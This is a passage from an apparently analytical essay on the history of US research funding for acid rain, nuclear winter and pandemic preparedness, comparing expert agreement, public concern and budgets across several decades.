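Canadian scientists also proposed limiting sulphate in rain and snow to 20 kilograms per hectare a year, which they thought would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. They had found acidic lakes where more than 25 to 35 kilograms fell, and none where less than 20 fell. The Americans pointed to Scandinavian lakes that had become acidic with only 10 kilograms. They preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acidic at several levels of sulphate and let politicians choose a level. This was scientifically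 reasonable, but it left negotiators without a number to put in a treaty.

For lakes, this counts as expert agreement, because both sides accepted the cause and direction of the harm and were arguing about its size. Riordan says many scientists had reached that view by 1981. There was no agreement about forests and crops. The 1980 Act came one to three years before American and Canadian scientists formally agreed about lakes, but three or four years after European scientists had. Members of Congress could have relied on the European work, so the Act is a much weaker counterexample than the German scare.

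### Did research take the place of controls?

The negotiations with Canada broke down in 1982, and Congress was also deadlocked. Members from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted power stations to cut their emissions, but members from midwestern states with high-sulphur coal firmly opposed this, as did President Reagan. Opponents said controls could cost up to $4 billion a year for as long as twenty years (about $13 billion a year in 2025 dollars). They wanted to see what a 27 per cent fall in sulphur dioxide emissions between 1974 and 1980 had achieved, and to do more research before deciding anything.

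Critics could fairly call this a delaying tactic. Riordan himself says that Reagan and his supporters in Congress consciously chose to expand NAPAP's research in the absence of a political solution. Spending more than doubled in fiscal 1985, soon after the deadlock. NAPAP's annual reports then made no policy recommendations. Opponents had demanded the research because the science was uncertain, and officials told GAO that it was still too uncertain to support any recommendations.

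But Carter had proposed the programme before Reagan took office, so it did not start as a substitute for controls. Supporters of controls also helped shape its expansion. They insisted that opponents show why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy, that the research plans have a realistic prospect of filling the gaps within five to ten years, and that the government actually provide the money. Those demands improved the research, whatever the opponents' motives.

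The research probably did not cause most of the delay either. Coal-state politicians and the president were powerful enough to block controls without it. West Germany tightened its limits on power stations in 1983 to protect forests, although it knew less about forest damage than Americans knew about damage to lakes, so uncertainty alone cannot explain why the United States waited. The politics changed in 1989, when George H. W. Bush, who favoured controls, became president and George Mitchell of Maine replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Congress then acted without waiting for NAPAP's final assessment.

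Disagreement raised the research budget because neither side could win on emission controls and both had a reason to support more research. A similar bargain had helped NASA in 1975. But unlike the 1977 ozone law, the acid rain law contained no legal trigger for regulation and called only for recommendations.

### A report that missed the law

NAPAP planned to publish assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989 that would bring its findings together and compare the costs and benefits of different controls. The special group responsible for writing them had drafted the first by September 1985, when the agencies appointed J. Laurence Kulp as the new director of research. Kulp was a geochemist who had run research at Weyerhaeuser, a timber company.

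Kulp decided to rework the draft, and the programme turned from economics and policy towards natural science. It disbanded the assessment group and stopped paying for models that combined the science with costs. In December 1985 officials promised the Senate the first assessment by the following spring. They later moved the date to June 1987, and the report appeared later that year. Kulp blamed a shortage of staff and the number of agencies that had to approve the text. GAO's account of a lesser document suggests he was right about the approvals, since 59 officials from 12 agencies, along with four presidential appointees, reviewed the annual report for 1985.

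Reviewers generally thought the science in NAPAP's 1987 assessment was excellent, but many criticised the executive summary for its emphasis and omissions. The planned second and third assessments never appeared. By the time NAPAP published its final assessment, Congress had already passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. One congressional aide called the report "totally irrelevant" to the law. Pielke and Betsill think this goes too far, since individual findings did reach Congress, but they agree that the programme had no reliable way to deliver them.

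Low spending on assessment was part of the problem. An official oversight board found that NAPAP had spent less than a tenth of its budget on it. The proportion was even lower in the early years. GAO counted $6.7 million for assessments through fiscal 1985, about 5 per cent of the $133 million the agencies had spent since October 1981.

Participants disagreed about who was responsible. Christopher Bernabo, NAPAP's first director, argued that a report in 1985 would have kept the programme in step with Congress, and he blamed the autocratic management that followed. He had an interest in defending the plan his successor dropped. John Knauss, a former head of NOAA, attributed the last delay mainly to politics, because the final assessment did not support every part of the Bush administration's proposals. Pielke and Betsill place more weight on the lack of outside pressure. Environmental lawyers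 had sued the EPA over ozone, but nobody sued to make NAPAP produce the assessments it had promised.

An earlier report might not have changed Congress's main decision, which was to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by about 10 million tons, roughly half of what coal-burning plants released. The agreement about lakes was already several years old. Better economic work could have helped more with the details, such as how quickly to cut emissions and whether to do more about nitrogen.

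### What half a billion dollars bought

NAPAP did answer the question that had stopped the talks with Canada. In 1984 the EPA began a national survey of lakes, and later streams, chosen by statistical sampling instead of concentrating on known trouble spots. Other teams used soil data from 145 river and lake basins to predict how the water would respond to more or less acid.

In an early 1990 article for a magazine of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Kulp used the results to argue that damage from acid rain ranged from negligible to modest. In the Adirondacks, the worst-affected region, 10 per cent of the lake area had a pH below 6, and 2 per cent was below 5. He expected little change over the next fifty years if the rain stayed the same. Measuring by area rather than by number of lakes makes the problem look smaller, because a few large lakes, which acid rain hardly affects,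 can outweigh many small ones.

His case on crops was stronger. In controlled experiments, maize, oats, potatoes and soybeans showed no significant loss of growth even under rain ten times as acidic as that in the eastern United States. Odén's fear for Swedish harvests therefore seems to have been mistaken, although his warning about fish was sound. Researchers found no general decline in American forests attributable to acid rain. The possible exception was red spruce high in the northern Appalachians, which acid may have made less able to withstand frost.

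Janetos, who managed research at the EPA from the mid-1980s, answers "both yes and no" when he asks whether the programme was worth the money. He thinks it spent too much on atmospheric chemistry and computer models of the air, and too little early on studying lakes and forests. Studies of living things take years, so when officials asked how far the damage extended, researchers could not quickly make up the missing work. Most of the detailed atmospheric work played no significant part in the debate over the 1990 law. Research on damage to buildings also fell short because it did not examine how owners decide when to repaint or repair.

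Even so, the programme was cheap compared with the controls. Opponents of the controls estimated that they would cost $4 billion a year, and the programme's entire cost would have paid for about six weeks of that. The surveys could have justified the expense by helping officials choose a slightly better policy, but only if the results had reached them in time.

Later official accounts give the research more credit. In a report to Congress, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (2005) wrote that the research of the 1980s "culminated in" the acid rain provisions of the 1990 law. The research did come first, but Congress passed the provisions before the programme published its final assessment. The provisions set a national cap on sulphur dioxide from power stations and let companies trade permits to emit it, which cost less than officials had expected. By 2002 some north-eastern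 lakes and streams were beginning to recover, but the programme warned that the most sensitive waters and forests would need deeper cuts in emissions.

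## Nuclear winter, 1982–2026: wide publicity and little research money

In fiscal 1986, American agencies spent $85 million on acid rain research and $5.5 million on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill much of the world after a nuclear war. Nuclear winter threatened far more people, and it had made front pages around the world in late 1983. The public heard about it before specialists had assessed it, but no large research budget followed.

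### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion releases enough heat to start fires across a city. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides what would follow into steps, each depending on the one before.

On flat ground in light winds, the city fires might merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from all sides and rises in a single hot column. Burning oil, plastics and asphalt give off much more thick black smoke than wood does. The soot in the smoke matters most because it absorbs sunlight.

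Hot air would carry the soot upwards, and rain would wash some of it out on the way. Soot that reached the stratosphere would be above nearly all rain and could stay there for months or years. Sunlight would warm it, making it rise higher, and winds would spread it around the Northern Hemisphere and perhaps the whole globe. With less sunlight reaching the ground, the land would cool and less rain would fall. Crops would then fail even in countries far from the war.

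The harm would also depend on the season. According to GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), smoke in July could severely damage northern crops, while the same smoke in January might do little harm if it cleared quickly. Nobody can test the whole sequence. Researchers can study volcanoes, forest fires and dust storms, but each resembles only part of it.

### A magazine article before the scientific paper

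Earlier studies of nuclear war had considered dust and damage to the ozone layer but overlooked smoke. Paul Crutzen, who had warned in 1970 about nitrogen oxides and ozone, noticed the omission. He had recently been in Brazil collecting smoke from slash-and-burn farming, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

In June 1982 Crutzen and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, published "Twilight at Noon" in *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal. They estimated that a nuclear war would burn an area of forest as large as Denmark, Norway and Sweden combined, along with at least 1.5 billion tons of fossil fuels, and that the smoke would make farming in the Northern Hemisphere almost impossible if the war came during the growing season. They did not calculate temperatures, but their paper counts as the first credible warning because it named a specific harm and its cause.

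Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, added temperature estimates by adapting models they had built to study volcanic eruptions. Their group, known as TTAPS from its members' initials, also included Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan. By their estimates, a war of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT) could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They thought that even 100 megatons, if aimed at cities, could bring months of frost.

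The public heard these conclusions before other scientists could read the paper. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an article critical of the theory in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that the organisers hired a public relations firm in April 1983 and that the campaign cost $100,000 (about $320,000 in 2025 dollars). On 30 October Sagan (1983) described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. The next day he presented them to scientists and reporters at a conference in Washington. *Science* published the paper nearly eight weeks later, on 23 December.

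Reason compared this way of releasing research to stock-market manipulation. The complaint has some merit, because reporters could not check an unpublished calculation. But the campaign succeeded in getting publicity, and Fellman recalled in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* (1989) that the story had made headlines worldwide before fading from view. Judging by press coverage, public concern about nuclear winter began in October 1983, more than a year before any official assessment.

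This concern did not become a demand for research. In an article for *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan called for cutting nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe between 500 and 2,000 warheads. People who feared nuclear winter could campaign for disarmament, as many were already doing, and had little reason to campaign for better climate models.

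### How the estimates changed

The TTAPS model was very simple. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and the planet as either all land or all ocean, so no warmth could reach the continents from the sea. It also ignored the seasons. Critics added that rain near the fires might remove much of the smoke before it spread. The TTAPS scientists acknowledged these weaknesses and asked for more research.

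In December 1984 the National Academy of Sciences completed its assessment, which the Pentagon had requested and paid for. It estimated that a 6,500-megaton war in summer would cool northern land by about 10 to 25°C for several weeks. (GAO gives the drop as 50 to 77 degrees Fahrenheit, apparently because someone converted 10 and 25 as temperatures rather than as temperature differences.) The Academy found the theory plausible but declined to endorse any specific number. In February 1985 NOAA's *Interagency Research Report for Assessing Climatic Effects of Nuclear War*, a plan for federal research, concluded that the hypothesis "cannot be accepted or rejected at this time".

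That September the international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) finished a three-year study by 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. It concluded that the indirect effects of a large nuclear war, including lost harvests, could do more harm worldwide than the explosions. Malone later wrote in a letter headed *Nuclear Winter* that this study had resolved the scientific issue.

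Researchers had not yet settled how severe the cooling would be. In the summer of 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". In their three-dimensional model, the oceans warmed the land and rain removed smoke as it spread, so the result was closer to autumn than to winter. They still expected serious harm, because a few cold weeks in the growing season can ruin a crop.

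| Estimate | Assumptions | Cooling over land |
|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | 5,000 megatons; no seasons or warmth from the sea | To about −20°C after a month |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1984 | 6,500 megatons, in summer | By about 10–25°C for several weeks |
| Three-dimensional models, late 1980s | War in summer | By 15–25°C |
| Three-dimensional models, late 1980s | War in winter | By a few degrees |
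| Improved models, early 1990s | Longer simulations; linked ocean and atmosphere | By 10–20°C |

The figures for the late 1980s come from a review of the research for civil-defence planners, *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense* (1988). They show that the estimates fell as climate models improved, but still indicated a danger. Uncertainty about the amount of smoke was harder to reduce. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (*Nature*, 1986) showed that published values varied so widely that the effects on climate could be either "comparatively minor" or "massive".

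Nuclear winter therefore only partly meets the test for expert agreement. By 1985 most specialists accepted that enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the ground, but they disagreed about how much soot would get there, and the lowest estimates implied little harm. Even if SCOPE's study counts as agreement, the publicity came nearly two years earlier.

### A proposal for $50 million

Congress held hearings on the theory and ordered the Pentagon to report on what it meant for nuclear policy. Congress was dissatisfied with the report it received in March 1985 and ordered another for the following March. But it did not pass a law creating a research programme on nuclear winter, although it had done so for ozone and acid rain.

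The research plan came from the White House instead. In February 1984 George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, asked for one, and NOAA's climate office assembled a committee of government and university scientists to write it. They gave priority to experiments with fires and to better climate models. GAO lists the sums they proposed for fiscal 1986:

| Option | Total for the year | In 2025 dollars |
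|---|---|---|
| No increase over fiscal 1985 | $3.5 million | About $10 million |
| Middle option | $7.5 million | About $22 million |
| Largest option | $14 million | About $41 million |
| Approved budget | $5.5 million | About $16 million |

The committee also considered asking for as much as $50 million in new money over about five years (roughly $150 million in 2025 dollars). After seeing a draft of GAO's report, the White House science office asked GAO to remove the options, saying it had supplied them in confidence. GAO published them anyway, on the grounds that many people already knew the figures.

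The Departments of Defense and Energy each provided $2.5 million for fiscal 1986, and the National Science Foundation provided $500,000. All three took the money from other work. An experiment on one large fire could cost between $400,000 and $1 million, so an increase of $2 million would pay for only two to five of them. Late in 1986, researchers burned 600 acres of national forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke (Science Musings, 1986). The 1986 plan included no biological research, although SCOPE had just warned that the indirect effects might be the worst.

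The research budget was small. The government had paid for little or no work on smoke before fiscal 1983, so comparing the budget with earlier years is almost uninformative. The one recorded increase was only 57 per cent, before adjusting for inflation. The programme also had no appropriation of its own, and the plan gave no duration for it.

GAO's figures stop in 1986. The three agencies intended to continue until 1990, but the published research suggests that the effort soon shrank. Scouras and colleagues found that the number of major studies and policy papers peaked shortly after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and was close to zero between 1994 and 2006.

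### Why the sums were small

Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War. This fits the gap after 1993, since governments had less reason to study the effects of a war they no longer expected. It cannot explain the small budget of 1986 or the fall in publications by 1987, which came years before the Cold War ended.

Scientific dispute is also a weak explanation for the low funding. Uncertainty about ozone and acid rain had helped to raise research budgets, and the Academy and SCOPE both asked for more work on nuclear winter. One difference is that research could not have removed some of the uncertainty about nuclear winter, because war plans were secret and nobody could know in advance which cities an enemy would attack or what the weather would be. An official could reasonably doubt that a bigger programme would produce an answer firm enough to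 act on.

The evidence for a conflict with defence policy is stronger. In its 1985 report, the Pentagon accepted that the effect was possible but argued that this only strengthened the case for deterrence. It also presented Reagan's missile-defence programme as part of the solution. Sagan told Congress that he would give the report a D if a graduate student had written it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. The White House science office complained that GAO gave the theory too much validity by discussing its policy implications.

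NATO officials went further. In *The Frosty Diplomacy of Nuclear Winter*, Turchetti (2022) found that the physicist Robert Chabbal secretly sabotaged Crutzen's plans to bring the subject into NATO's science programme because he feared the effect on nuclear deterrence. *Trading Global Catastrophes* (2021) describes how NATO officials gradually dropped nuclear winter from the research they sponsored and promoted subjects that better suited the alliance's diplomacy.

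The American record is more mixed, because the Pentagon also paid for the Academy's assessment and nearly half of the 1986 programme. Its Defense Nuclear Agency spoke of "atmospheric trauma" in a February 1984 briefing, according to declassified records from the National Security Archive (2022). Defence officials were evidently willing to study smoke, as long as they did not have to change their plans because of the results.

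The Pentagon probably also had less need of a research programme than the opponents of acid rain controls, whom members of Congress were pressing to accept expensive rules. Nuclear winter had not brought Congress close to cutting the nuclear arsenal, so the Pentagon could wait for better science without offering to pay for much of it.

No agency wanted to take responsibility for the problem, either. NASA had lobbied for a permanent role in ozone research, but when three of its scientists worked on the TTAPS paper, the director of their research centre was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Sagan had to talk him out of his objections. In 1985 a spokesman for the federal civil-defence agency admitted that the agency "has not gone into the long-range implications", as the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*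 reported. The scientists who drafted the research plan had wanted a full-time manager, but they got a committee that could advise the three agencies and had no power to direct their spending.

The best explanation for why budgets stayed small for so long is that no agency was willing to fund the research, though their reluctance was partly a result of the conflict with defence policy. Nuclear winter also had no equivalent of the satellite pictures of the ozone hole, because only a nuclear war could have provided one.

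The theory of nuclear winter may have influenced policy anyway. In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) credit it with helping to end the arms race, and quote the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as calling it "a great stimulus to us". Scouras and colleagues consider this claim speculative and find no definitive evidence that the theory changed either side's nuclear policy. Gorbachev was speaking years later, and he also had economic and political reasons to want fewer weapons.

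### The revival since 2007

Research resumed in 2007, when Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues modelled a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities and sent 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They estimated that the world would cool by an average of about 1.25°C for several years and that rainfall would decrease by 10 per cent. For a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot, they estimated cooling of 7 to 8°C.

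These averages include the oceans, which cool slowly, so they look milder than the land temperatures projected in the 1980s. The new results were worse in one respect. Faster computers could simulate a decade instead of a few weeks, and in these longer simulations sunlight kept the soot aloft for years.

Researchers still disagree about the amount of smoke. A 2014 study that modeled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan found cooling of up to 1.6°C. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, used the same war and the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. This was mainly because its simulated fire had less fuel and did not become a firestorm, so less soot rose high enough to last. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the fire was not typical of a densely populated city. In 2020 researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found a stronger effect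 than the Los Alamos team had, but a shorter one than the 2014 study had.

The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* links the disagreement to institutional interests and argues that scientists in the weapons complex have played down independent researchers' findings. The Livermore study fits this account poorly because Livermore also designs nuclear weapons.

Robock's group then studied the effects on food. A 2020 study of the India–Pakistan war estimated that global production of four staple crops would fall by about 12 per cent in a single year, four times the largest drop on record. In 2022 Xia and colleagues estimated that a war producing 37 million tonnes of soot would starve 1 to 2 billion people by the end of the second year, and that one producing 150 million tonnes would starve more than 5 billion, out of an assumed population of 6.7 billion.

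These estimates assume that international food trade stops completely, and they use soot amounts that other scientists dispute. But they leave out shortages of fertiliser and fuel, damage from ultraviolet light, and the collapse of governments, all of which would raise the number of deaths. They are best read as estimates of what would happen if that much soot reached the stratosphere, which is the least certain step.

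According to Robock and colleagues, the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security still would not fund their work, and the National Science Foundation and NASA were not interested in proposals. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency did, however, pay for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies. The group continued its work with grants for other topics, such as volcanoes. Then, in 2017, a programme manager at Open Philanthropy, a private American grant-maker, phoned Robock for advice on a different project. Robock asked whether Open Philanthropy would consider funding nuclear winter research, and it paid for three years of work and renewed the grant in 2020. By 2023 the funded work had produced 18 journal articles. Private donors, who have also paid for alignment research, could fund nuclear winter research without first settling which agency was responsible for it.

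Official interest returned more slowly. Congress ordered a new study in its defence authorisation act for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It was the Academies' first comprehensive study of the subject in forty years. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates at every stage from the explosions to their social effects. It recommended research on many of these stages but did not rank its recommendations, citing the number of disciplines and agencies involved.

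Susan Solomon, a co-author who had led the 1986 ozone expedition to Antarctica, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that the work had shown her how much depends on the fuel at the target and the way smoke rises. She considered the omission of radioactive fallout a major limitation. Antonio Busalacchi, who also worked on the study, called for a "whole-of-government approach", according to AIP. The drafters of the 1985 plan had wanted something similar. No dedicated American programme appears to have followed so far.

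The United Nations General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up its own panel, over the opposition of some nuclear-armed states. Its 21 members are examining the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and the world economy, in the first such UN study since 1988. Their mandate includes identifying gaps in the research but not funding work to fill them. The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026 and scheduled a week of meetings in Geneva for September. It will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

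## Pandemic preparedness, 1989–2026: budgets that follow outbreaks and attacks

Infectious disease produces a visible event that alarms people every few years, whereas nuclear winter never has. Anthrax, bird flu, swine flu, Ebola and COVID-19 each frightened Americans and brought emergency money or a larger budget within about two years. Specialists had agreed on the general danger before any of these scares.

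### A forecast without a name or a date

By the 1970s many doctors in rich countries thought they had largely beaten infectious disease. In *Crowded at the Summit*, the biologist and Nobel laureate Lederberg (1993) wrote that it had taken AIDS to provoke a new look at infections that people thought they had conquered. The experts agreed about the risk only after a disaster had prompted them to reassess it.

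The credible warning dates from 1989, when Stephen Morse and John LaMontagne organised a conference on emerging viruses at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Morse described his reasoning in *Viral Traffic on the Move* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003). Many "new" infections already exist in other species and reach people when farming, travel or some other change exposes people to them. Nobody can prepare a vaccine for an unknown virus, but health services can watch for unusual clusters of illness and respond quickly, whatever the cause.

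Expert agreement followed in 1992, when a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, wrote in *Emerging Infections* that "we can also be confident that new diseases will emerge". The committee traced the danger to microbial evolution, population growth, travel, deforestation and the breakdown of sanitation in wars. It also noted that the United States had no comprehensive system for detecting outbreaks, and that several American laboratories overseas had closed in the previous two decades. It asked for better surveillance and more NIH research.

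This meets the test for agreement because the committee stated the cause and direction of the harm, and specialists did not seriously dispute either. The committee also said plainly that nobody could predict where or when a particular disease would appear. Specialists could still disagree about whether the next pandemic would be influenza or something unfamiliar, and whether it would come in five years or fifty. The 2,500 scientists and clinicians from more than 70 countries who attended the first International Conference on Emerging Infectious Diseases in 1998 readily agreed that countries had to cooperate on tracking infections, according to Relias Media's *Emerging infections threaten 21st century global village*.

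Uncertainty about the pathogen matters less for surveillance than for vaccines, because a vaccine needs a specific target. The uncertainty also made the warning politically hard to act on, since no official could say which disease the money would stop.

For most of the 1990s, expert agreement led to little funding. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote a plan and started a journal, and volunteers set up an email list for reporting outbreaks. Morse wrote that the threat of bioterrorism, which had not been the subject of his conference, brought public health its first real infusion of new money in decades.

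### Money for bioterrorism before the public worried

In 1995 a religious sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The weapon was chemical, but it made a germ attack easier to imagine. President Bill Clinton had been pressing his staff about the subject for years. In his January 1999 *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences*, Clinton (1999) thanked Lederberg for bringing him a panel of specialists the year before, because "I then had experts to cite for my concern". Until then, he joked, people might have thought he was reading too many novels. In this account, the president's worry came first and the panel helped him justify it. This fits Haas's concession that leaders may take the advice that serves ends they already have.

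The sums grew quickly from a low base. In June 1998 the White House asked Congress for an extra $294 million (about $580 million in 2025 dollars) to defend against chemical and biological attacks, partly by building the first civilian stockpile of antidotes and antibiotics (White House, 1998). The health department was spending $158 million on countering bioterrorism in fiscal 1999 and requested $230 million for the next year, according to a briefing preserved by The American Presidency Project. The White House (1999) wanted $43.4 million of new money for research, an increase of almost 150 per cent, mostly for vaccines against diseases such as smallpox and anthrax.

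Public concern prompted hardly any of this. Since 1987, Gallup has asked Americans to name, in their own words, the country's most urgent health problem. Bioterrorism was not among the answers recorded in September 2000.

Specialists were divided too. In *Bioterrorism*, Health Secretary Shalala (1999) called the likelihood of an attack "entirely unknown". GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2001) reported that some experts expected attacks, while others thought them unlikely because germs are hard to process into a lethal form and spread over a large area. GAO published the report on 28 September 2001, less than a week before the first case of anthrax became public.

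### The anthrax letters

That autumn someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people. In November, 22 per cent of Americans named bioterrorism as the most urgent health problem, ahead of cancer and the cost of care, at 19 per cent each (Carlson, 2001, *Americans Call Bioterrorism Most Urgent U.S. Health Problem*).

Far fewer people thought they were in danger themselves. In a survey described by the Harvard Gazette (2001), 9 per cent thought they or a close relative were likely to contract anthrax in the coming year, compared with 73 per cent for flu. Worry was more common, but even at the height of the scare only about a third told Gallup (2002) that they were worried about anthrax affecting them or their family. People seem to have seen anthrax more as an attack on the country than as a threat to their own households.

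Congress already had a response to draw on. At a U.S. Senate hearing that October, Senator Edward Kennedy recalled that he and Senator Bill Frist had worked on the problem for three years and had passed one law. The week before, they had proposed a fivefold increase in spending to deal with the consequences of an attack. This fits Kingdon's theory, which predicts that proposals are developed before a policy window opens.

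Research funding grew even faster. Anthony Fauci, then director of the NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), told the Senate in *The NIH Biodefense Research Program* (2005) that NIH appropriations for biodefence research rose from $53 million in fiscal 2001 to $1.5 billion in fiscal 2003 (about $96 million and $2.6 billion in 2025 dollars). That is a 27-fold rise after inflation in two years, far above the tenfold threshold for a large research budget.

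All federal spending on biological weapons defence, including the military's, rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal 2001 to $5.0 billion in fiscal 2002 (about $2.4 billion and $8.9 billion in 2025 dollars), according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). Research was still the smaller part of this total. The Center complained that less than 2 per cent of the spending since 2001 had gone on stopping states and terrorists from acquiring such weapons.

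Some scientists opposed the research money. Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, predicted in Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* (2002) that much of it would go to projects too weak to win funding under the old standards. He also thought that giving more people access to dangerous germs would make an accidental or deliberate release more likely. In 2005, more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter arguing that prioritising biodefence was harming research on more common infections.

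Officials answered that the biodefence money had never been available for other microbiology. According to the NIH (2005), the administration had decided to give the new money to some agency, and the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have received it if the NIH had not. This defence implies that the government set the sum for security reasons and then found scientists to spend it.

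Ebright's criticism was weaker on usefulness than on safety. Treatment Action Group's *To double or not to double* shows that the administration's request for fiscal 2003 included $376 million for basic research, $533 million for drug screening, diagnostics and animal tests, $134 million for clinical trials, and $430 million for secure laboratories and other security. Much of the basic research was on immunity and how microbes cause disease, which has uses well beyond anthrax. But the risk from handling dangerous germs was real. In 2008 the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters.

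Experts agreed about the risk of natural pandemics in 1992, but large sums did not follow for a decade. Money for defence against bioterrorism came within months of the anthrax letters, even though experts had disagreed about whether terrorists would use germs. This is only a partial counterexample to the claim that agreement must come first, because nobody doubted that anthrax kills, and the letters partly settled the dispute over how likely an attack was.

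### BioShield and the slow decline after 2003

Drug companies had little reason to develop medicines that the world might never use. Clinton had told the Academy in 1999 that the government had to pay because "there is no market" for such products. Congress tried to create one in 2004 with Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years (about $9 billion in 2025 dollars) to buy vaccines and drugs for a stockpile, so that companies could count on a customer.

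BioShield was meant for buying finished products rather than for research. In its largest early purchase, the health department ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $879 million, then cancelled the contract and recovered nearly all of the money. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, list later purchases that succeeded, including 20 million doses of a safer smallpox vaccine for $505 million. Their figures also show that officials moved about $2 billion out of the fund, some of which paid for developing medicines rather than buying them. Most of it went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an agency Congress created in 2006 to help companies turn promising research into usable products, while $304 million went to NIAID and $137 million to pandemic influenza.

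Sell and Watson's budget series makes it possible to separate research spending from spending on stockpiles and emergency services. The figures below are actual government spending.

| Programme | Fiscal 2006 | Fiscal 2012 | Fiscal 2012 in 2025 dollars | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIAID research | $1,604 million | $1,308 million | About $1.8 billion | Down 28% |
| BARDA and its forerunner | $54 million | $415 million | About $580 million | Nearly sevenfold |
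| National stockpile | $474 million | $534 million | About $750 million | Little changed |
| State and local health departments | $823 million | $657 million | About $920 million | Down 30% |
| Hospital preparedness grants | $474 million | $375 million | About $525 million | Down 31% |

Combined funding for research and product development fell by only about 9 per cent, because BARDA's growth offset most of NIAID's loss, while funding for health departments and hospitals fell by nearly a third. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found a similar difference over a longer period. Hospital preparedness funding fell from 2003 to 2018 and CDC funding for prevention and preparedness fell after 2011, while NIH spending on prevention rose.

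The usual description of pandemic budgets, "panic and neglect", therefore fits spending on nurses, laboratories and planners better than spending on research. NIAID's biodefence research budget in 2012 was still about 19 times its 2001 level after inflation, although hardly anyone still named bioterrorism as the country's most urgent health problem. The share who did had fallen from 22 per cent to 1 per cent within a year of the anthrax letters. Downs would have expected a programme to continue after public alarm had faded.

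The research also survived because it served other purposes. Sell and Watson classified $64.9 billion of the $78.8 billion in their series as funding for programmes with goals beyond biodefence. BARDA, for instance, awarded $959 million for new antibiotics between 2010 and 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. Scientists, hospitals and patients with no interest in terrorism had reasons to defend such spending. Because the totals include money for these other goals, they overstate the effort against pandemics.

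### Bird flu, swine flu and Ebola

By the end of 2005, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about half of the roughly 140 people known to have caught it, none of them in the United States. On 1 November that year, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency money (about $11.7 billion in 2025 dollars). He wanted to spend $2.8 billion of it on developing a faster way to make flu vaccine, using cell cultures instead of hens' eggs. Most of the rest would go to vaccines, antiviral drugs and planning. Congress appropriated $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion in June 2006.

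Public concern rose at about the same time. In a poll that began six days after Bush's request, 10 per cent of Americans named flu or bird flu as the most urgent health problem, up from 2 per cent the year before (Carroll, *Bird Flu Concerns Rise as Most Urgent Health Problem*). Carroll attributed the rise to news reports, which by then included the president's plan, so the poll cannot show whether Bush was following the public or had helped to alarm it.

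Gallup's main question also understates concern, because each person names only one top problem. When pollsters asked directly in the same survey, half of Americans said they were very or somewhat worried about catching a deadly virus from abroad. The share worried about a disease spread by terrorists had barely fallen, from 46 per cent in 2003 to 43 per cent, even though hardly anyone still named bioterrorism as the top problem.

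The 2009 H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic was much milder than officials had feared. Congress appropriated about $7.7 billion for it (about $11.5 billion in 2025 dollars), mainly for vaccine and response costs. Sixteen per cent of Americans named it as the top health problem. The government distributed tens of millions of masks from the national stockpile and did not fully replace them.

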